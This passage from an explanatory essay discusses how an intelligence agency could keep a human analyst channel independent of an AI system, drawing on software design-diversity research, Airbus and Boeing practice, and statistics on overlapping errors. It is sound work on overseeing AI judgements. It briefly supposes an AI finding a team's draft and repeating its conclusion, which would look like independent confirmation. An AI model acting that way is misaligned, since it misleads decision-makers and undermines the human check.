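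The editors' errors were also mostly individual. Their agreement on the tier of a pitch was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.05 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the trained models agreed with one another at 0.50 to 0.60. A judge whose answers are largely noise will be independent of any AI. Somebody who guessed the tiers at random would also have a phi of zero, yet would correct a quarter of the models' errors. A low correlation is therefore useful only when the people are also accurate.

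The AI models also differed. The online workers were compared with general-purpose models, which learn from much the same public writing that shapes people's beliefs, whereas the editors were compared with models trained on the record of what journals had published, which no editor has studied pitch by pitch. Giving the AI information that people lack is a form of forced diversity, and it may have helped make the models' errors independent of the editors'. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of noise in the editors' judgements.

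The correct answers were based on journal prestige, which depends partly on things a short pitch leaves out, such as the quality of the data. Some human and AI errors were therefore unavoidable. Such errors would normally increase the overlap, so the near-zero figure is more surprising and the small sample a greater concern.

None of the people in these studies were intelligence or military analysts. The editors come closest, because their job is to judge material that nobody can check at the time. Their independence from the AI would carry over to a crisis team only if the team's errors were also mostly individual, unlike the errors of 1973 and 2002.

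## Designing and testing a separate human channel

A human team that never sees the AI's answer can still make the AI's mistakes if it reads the same reports, answers the same question and reasons in the same way. Engineers face a similar problem with redundant programs. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) reviews their solutions. It was written for British nuclear companies considering reactor protection systems run entirely by software.

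Littlewood and Strigini call each solution a "diversity-seeking decision" to distinguish what a manager orders from what the order achieves. A manager can tell two teams to use different methods, but the system becomes safer only if the teams then make different mistakes and those mistakes cause failures on different cases.

Little evidence supports any particular choice. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999), in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, point out that each experiment produced several versions of only one program, so a choice that helped in one experiment might not help with other programs. Littlewood and Strigini offer their advice as informed opinion, and applying it to analysts requires further extrapolation.

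Separating the teams may achieve little on its own. If a mistake is so natural that 90% of teams would make it, two separate teams will both make it 81% of the time. Reducing that rate much further requires changing the second team's task so that the mistake is less natural.

### Sources, questions, methods and people

The most radical change is to give the two channels different information. One might work mainly from satellite images and the other from intercepted messages, so the same false report would be less likely to mislead both. In 2002, a team that had never read Curveball's reports could not have repeated his claims about mobile laboratories.

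Different sources would not remove a shared assumption about what the adversary wants, because analysts bring that assumption to whatever they read. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warn that if engineers are unsure how a reactor plant behaves in rare situations, the uncertainty will probably affect both protection programs, whichever sensors each one uses. A broad deception can also reach both sets of sources, as Egypt's and Syria's did in 1973.

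An easier step is to give both channels the same reports but have the human team read the originals. An AI system may translate messages, summarise them and choose which of several thousand an analyst sees. A team that reads only what the AI chose is influenced by its selection, even if the team never sees the AI's conclusion. Reading the originals avoids errors of selection and summary, but any falsehoods in the reports still reach both channels, and the team will get through far fewer documents.

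The wording of the question can also change which cases are hard. Littlewood and Strigini cite a game in which players take turns choosing numbers from one to nine, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. It is mathematically identical to noughts and crosses but much harder to play. An agency could ask one channel whether Syria will attack this month and the other what Syria would be doing now if it were about to attack. The second question directs attention to preparations that a military exercise might hide.

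Some evidence from software suggests that wording matters. In one experiment, teams given the same formal specification tended to share design details with each other but not with teams given an equivalent specification in another notation. However, rewording a question for the human channel cannot correct a false premise that both versions contain. The more the versions differ, the more often the channels will disagree only because they answered different questions.

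Different analytic methods might expose different faulty inferences. One channel could list competing explanations and look for evidence against each, while the other could start from how often similar military build-ups have led to war. Neither method can make up for missing facts. Littlewood and Strigini find using different methods attractive in software too, but they describe their own examples as speculation because engineers know too little about where each method is weak.

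Selecting people for their personalities or styles of thinking has the least support. Littlewood and Strigini report an experiment that found a benefit from using different techniques but none from this kind of selection. Differences in expertise look more promising but are harder to use when specialists are scarce. If an agency has only two specialists in a country's missile forces and puts one in each channel, each channel lacks the other specialist's knowledge. If both specialists advise both channels, they may spread the same misconceptions to both.

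Littlewood and Strigini generally expect differences introduced early in a project to help more than later ones, because the effects carry through to the rest of the work. By that reasoning, different sources or questions should matter more than different ways of analysing the same summary.

Any of these changes can also make a channel less accurate. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish weaknesses that come with a useful strength from those that bring no benefit, and advise removing the second kind even if that makes the channels more alike. Working without AI summaries can make a human team less accurate, but the team needs to do so to keep its judgement separate. Taking away its databases, maps or spreadsheets would add errors without making its judgement usefully different.

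### Recording the judgement before contact

The team should write down its judgement before it sees the AI's, since the workers in Shi and colleagues' study who had seen Sonnet's suggestions corrected far fewer of its errors. Littlewood and Strigini note a similar difficulty in software review, where people who see a finished solution sometimes miss mistakes they would be unlikely to make if they solved the problem themselves.

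A useful record would contain the team's answer as a probability, its main reasons, the reports it relied on and the time. After submitting it, the analysts could read the AI's answer, discuss it and change their minds, provided the agency kept both the original and the revised judgement. The agency would then benefit from the discussion and still have a record of what the team thought on its own. It could not measure how far the channels' errors overlap from the revised judgement alone, because that judgement already contains some of the AI's errors.

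The agency must also keep the AI from seeing the team's judgement. A system that searches the agency's files could find the team's draft and repeat its conclusion, which would look like independent confirmation.

Some news has to reach both channels, such as the discovery that an informant has been lying. In the NASA experiment with 20 versions, the coordinators sent each programmer's question, with the answer, to every team. Littlewood and Strigini thought this risked spreading one programmer's view of the problem, and preferred formal corrections that left out the questioner's reasoning. An intelligence agency could likewise tell both channels that it has withdrawn a report, without telling either one what the other had concluded from it.

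### What isolation costs: Airbus and Boeing

Airbus accepted the cost of separate development. Traverse (2003) lists two dissimilar types of computer in the company's electronic flight controls as a protection against design and manufacturing errors. According to Popov and colleagues, Airbus wrote one version in a specialised control language that a tool translated into code, and developed the other conventionally. Two versions form a pair that can switch itself off if they disagree, and a second pair can then take over. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that an aircraft needs this because the system must not send wrong signals but must also remain available.

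Airbus did not rely on this diversity to get its aircraft certified. Littlewood and colleagues describe it as an additional reason for confidence in aircraft that depended on software more than any earlier airliner. In 2001, they knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design in any system that used diverse versions. The absence of known failures is weak evidence for diversity, since each version was probably very reliable on its own.

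Boeing originally planned to write the 777's main flight control software in three languages. According to an account published by the University of Bielefeld, it decided instead to write one program and compile it for three different processors. The change raised Boeing's short-term costs, so saving money does not explain it.

Boeing's main reason was that isolation hinders the conversations that catch errors in requirements. On an earlier design, the 7J7, its programmers exchanged so many questions and clarifications with the engineers responsible for the requirements that the exchanges "irreparably undermined the independence of the three teams", in the company's words. The 777's final flight control software still arrived 11 months late after scores of changes, according to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995).

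Littlewood and Strigini, like Salako and Strigini, object that three imperfectly separated versions might still have been better than one. Conversation presumably improved the requirements for every version, and was more useful because three teams were questioning the same document. In a reactor software experiment, two teams had revealed ambiguities in a specification by reading it differently.

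Analysts also need to ask officials what a question means, and ask the people who gathered a report how far to trust it. An agency can allow these conversations while forbidding contact between the two channels. But if both channels question the same officials, each may learn from them what the other thinks.

### Combining different checkers

A weaker second checker can be worth more than another one just like the first. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed this in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, using data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to look for faults by reading code or to test the program by running it. The students then examined two programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds that signalling contractors had made. The results cover 27 code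 readers and 36 testers.

From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would survive different combinations of checkers working separately.

| Checkers | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| One code reader | 42.6% |
| One tester | 48.3% |
| Two code readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One code reader and one tester | 18.9% |

Testers caught fewer faults than code readers overall, but pairing a code reader with a tester caught more faults than pairing two code readers. The two groups had trouble with different faults. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, and another by 78% of the code readers but only 19% of the testers. Mixed pairs missed slightly fewer faults than the 20.6% expected if the two groups' misses had been independent.

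The covariance result for programs also applies here, and it guarantees that a mixed pair will do better than a pair using the same method twice only when the two methods are equally good. If one method is weaker, pairing it with the stronger one may work less well than using the stronger one twice. In this experiment, a checker with the same chance of missing each fault would have been a better partner for a code reader than a second code reader, as long as that chance was below 57%.

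Results from students looking for planted faults are a rough guide to how professional analysts would perform, and the figures leave out false alarms. Programmers can usually confirm a fault once somebody points it out, so every extra detection is useful, but nobody can look up the answer when two channels disagree about whether an attack is coming.

The result therefore applies best to defects that people can verify, such as a mistranslated message or one informant counted as three. Reviewers have to read the AI's analysis to find these defects, and after that they can't be part of the unaided channel. The same analysts could do both jobs if they recorded their own judgement before reading the AI's analysis.

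### Logging and scoring both channels

An agency can measure how much the two channels' errors overlap by logging both judgements on every question and scoring them when events settle the answer. Suppose that, of 1,000 settled questions, the AI was wrong on 100, the human team on 250, and both on 60.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team right | 710 | 40 |
| Team wrong | 190 | 60 |

The correction rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. If the errors were independent, both channels would have been wrong on only 25 questions, and phi is 0.27. In the log, the channels disagreed on 230 questions, and the team was right on 40 of them, or 17%. When the channels disagree and nothing else indicates which is right, the decision-maker should usually follow the AI.

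The agency must score every settled question, including those on which the channels agreed. If it investigated only the disagreements, it would find the 40 errors the team caught but none of the 60 that both channels made, and the correction rate would appear to be 100%.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of AI errors in the log, because only those show whether the team would have caught one. With 100 errors and a correction rate of 40%, the 95% margin is:

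1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.096

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors.

| AI errors in the log | Margin around a 40% correction rate | Questions needed if the AI is wrong on 10% | Questions needed if the AI is wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 points | 250 | 1,250 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
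| 400 | ±5 points | 4,000 | 20,000 |

A better AI makes the human channel harder to evaluate because it makes fewer errors for the team to catch. Comparing two ways of organising the team is harder still. If each arrangement were tested on different questions, reliably detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% in the share of AI errors caught would take nearly 400 AI errors per arrangement.

These margins assume that the errors are unrelated. Suppose the 100 errors come from 20 situations with five questions each, and the team always gets all five right or all five wrong because the answers depend on the same judgement. The log then contains only 20 separate pieces of evidence, and the margin is about 21 points.

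Changes to the AI also make the log out of date. Littlewood and colleagues say that the cautious approach after repairing a program is to treat it as new and count only its experience since the repair. An agency that replaces its AI model every few months would never accumulate much of a record. Human judgements made without AI remain valid, however, so the agency can recover some of the record by running the new model on the old questions, using only the reports available at the time. This works only if the model did not learn the outcomes in training.

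### What testing cannot establish

Analysts can detect a large overlap from a log fairly quickly, but they cannot use it to show that joint errors are extremely rare. Even showing with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, because 0.999^4,600 is about 1%. Engineers were able to complete a test of this kind for the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England because a computer can simulate thousands of emergencies.

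A government cannot do the same with crises, because at ten serious ones a year, 4,600 would take 460 years. The two channels would also have to make no joint errors in that time. A single joint error would raise the requirement to about 6,600 crises.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of systems that must almost never fail. Their example was a flight system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

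If the versions failed independently, engineers could calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the versions' failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second, each failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, a majority vote fails about once in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, the vote's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 hours.

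They then show why testing cannot justify assuming independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of tests would probably show no joint failures, so engineers might conclude that the versions are independent and predict about three joint failures in ten billion hours. The true rate is over 300 times higher. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence, but no feasible experiment can establish it for systems this reliable.

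Analysts and AI systems are wrong far more often than flight computers, so the extreme figures do not apply to them. But serious crises are so rare that the same problem arises even at these higher error rates. If the log contains five crises and the channels were never wrong together, the true rate of joint errors in crises could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### Routine questions and crises

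Most questions in the log will be routine, such as whether a government will hold a planned election or a ceasefire will last until the end of the month. Test results carry over only to similar cases, and crises differ in ways that affect both channels. In a crisis, an adversary may be trying to deceive them, reports may be few and contradictory, and there may be little time to check anything.

Routine scores are still useful for checking whether the team is competent and whether its probabilities are reliable, meaning that events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. They can also help detect when the team is no longer working separately from the AI. If the team starts agreeing with the AI more often, including when the AI is wrong, someone may be consulting it before the team submits its judgement.

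Bad results on routine questions probably predict performance in a crisis better than good results do. If both channels misread a government in ordinary times because they rely on the same sources, they will probably misread it in a crisis too. A team that catches many of the AI's everyday errors may do so because it knows the region's politics well, which may not help it recognise a deception.

Scoring each kind of question separately, such as those on which an adversary had a reason to mislead, would keep many easy questions from hiding poor results on hard ones. But the groups that matter most will be small, and with ten AI errors in a group, a 40% correction rate has a margin of error of plus or minus 30 points.

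An agency could add to these cases by running exercises in which both channels analyse a fictional crisis with false reports planted among the true ones. The organisers would know the right answer and could run as many exercises as they could afford. They would learn most by basing the planted reports on real deceptions, as the railway experiment based its faults on real mistakes. Historical crises could serve the same purpose for the human team, but an AI model's training data probably includes how they ended. However, exercises can test the channels only against deceptions that the organisers thought of.
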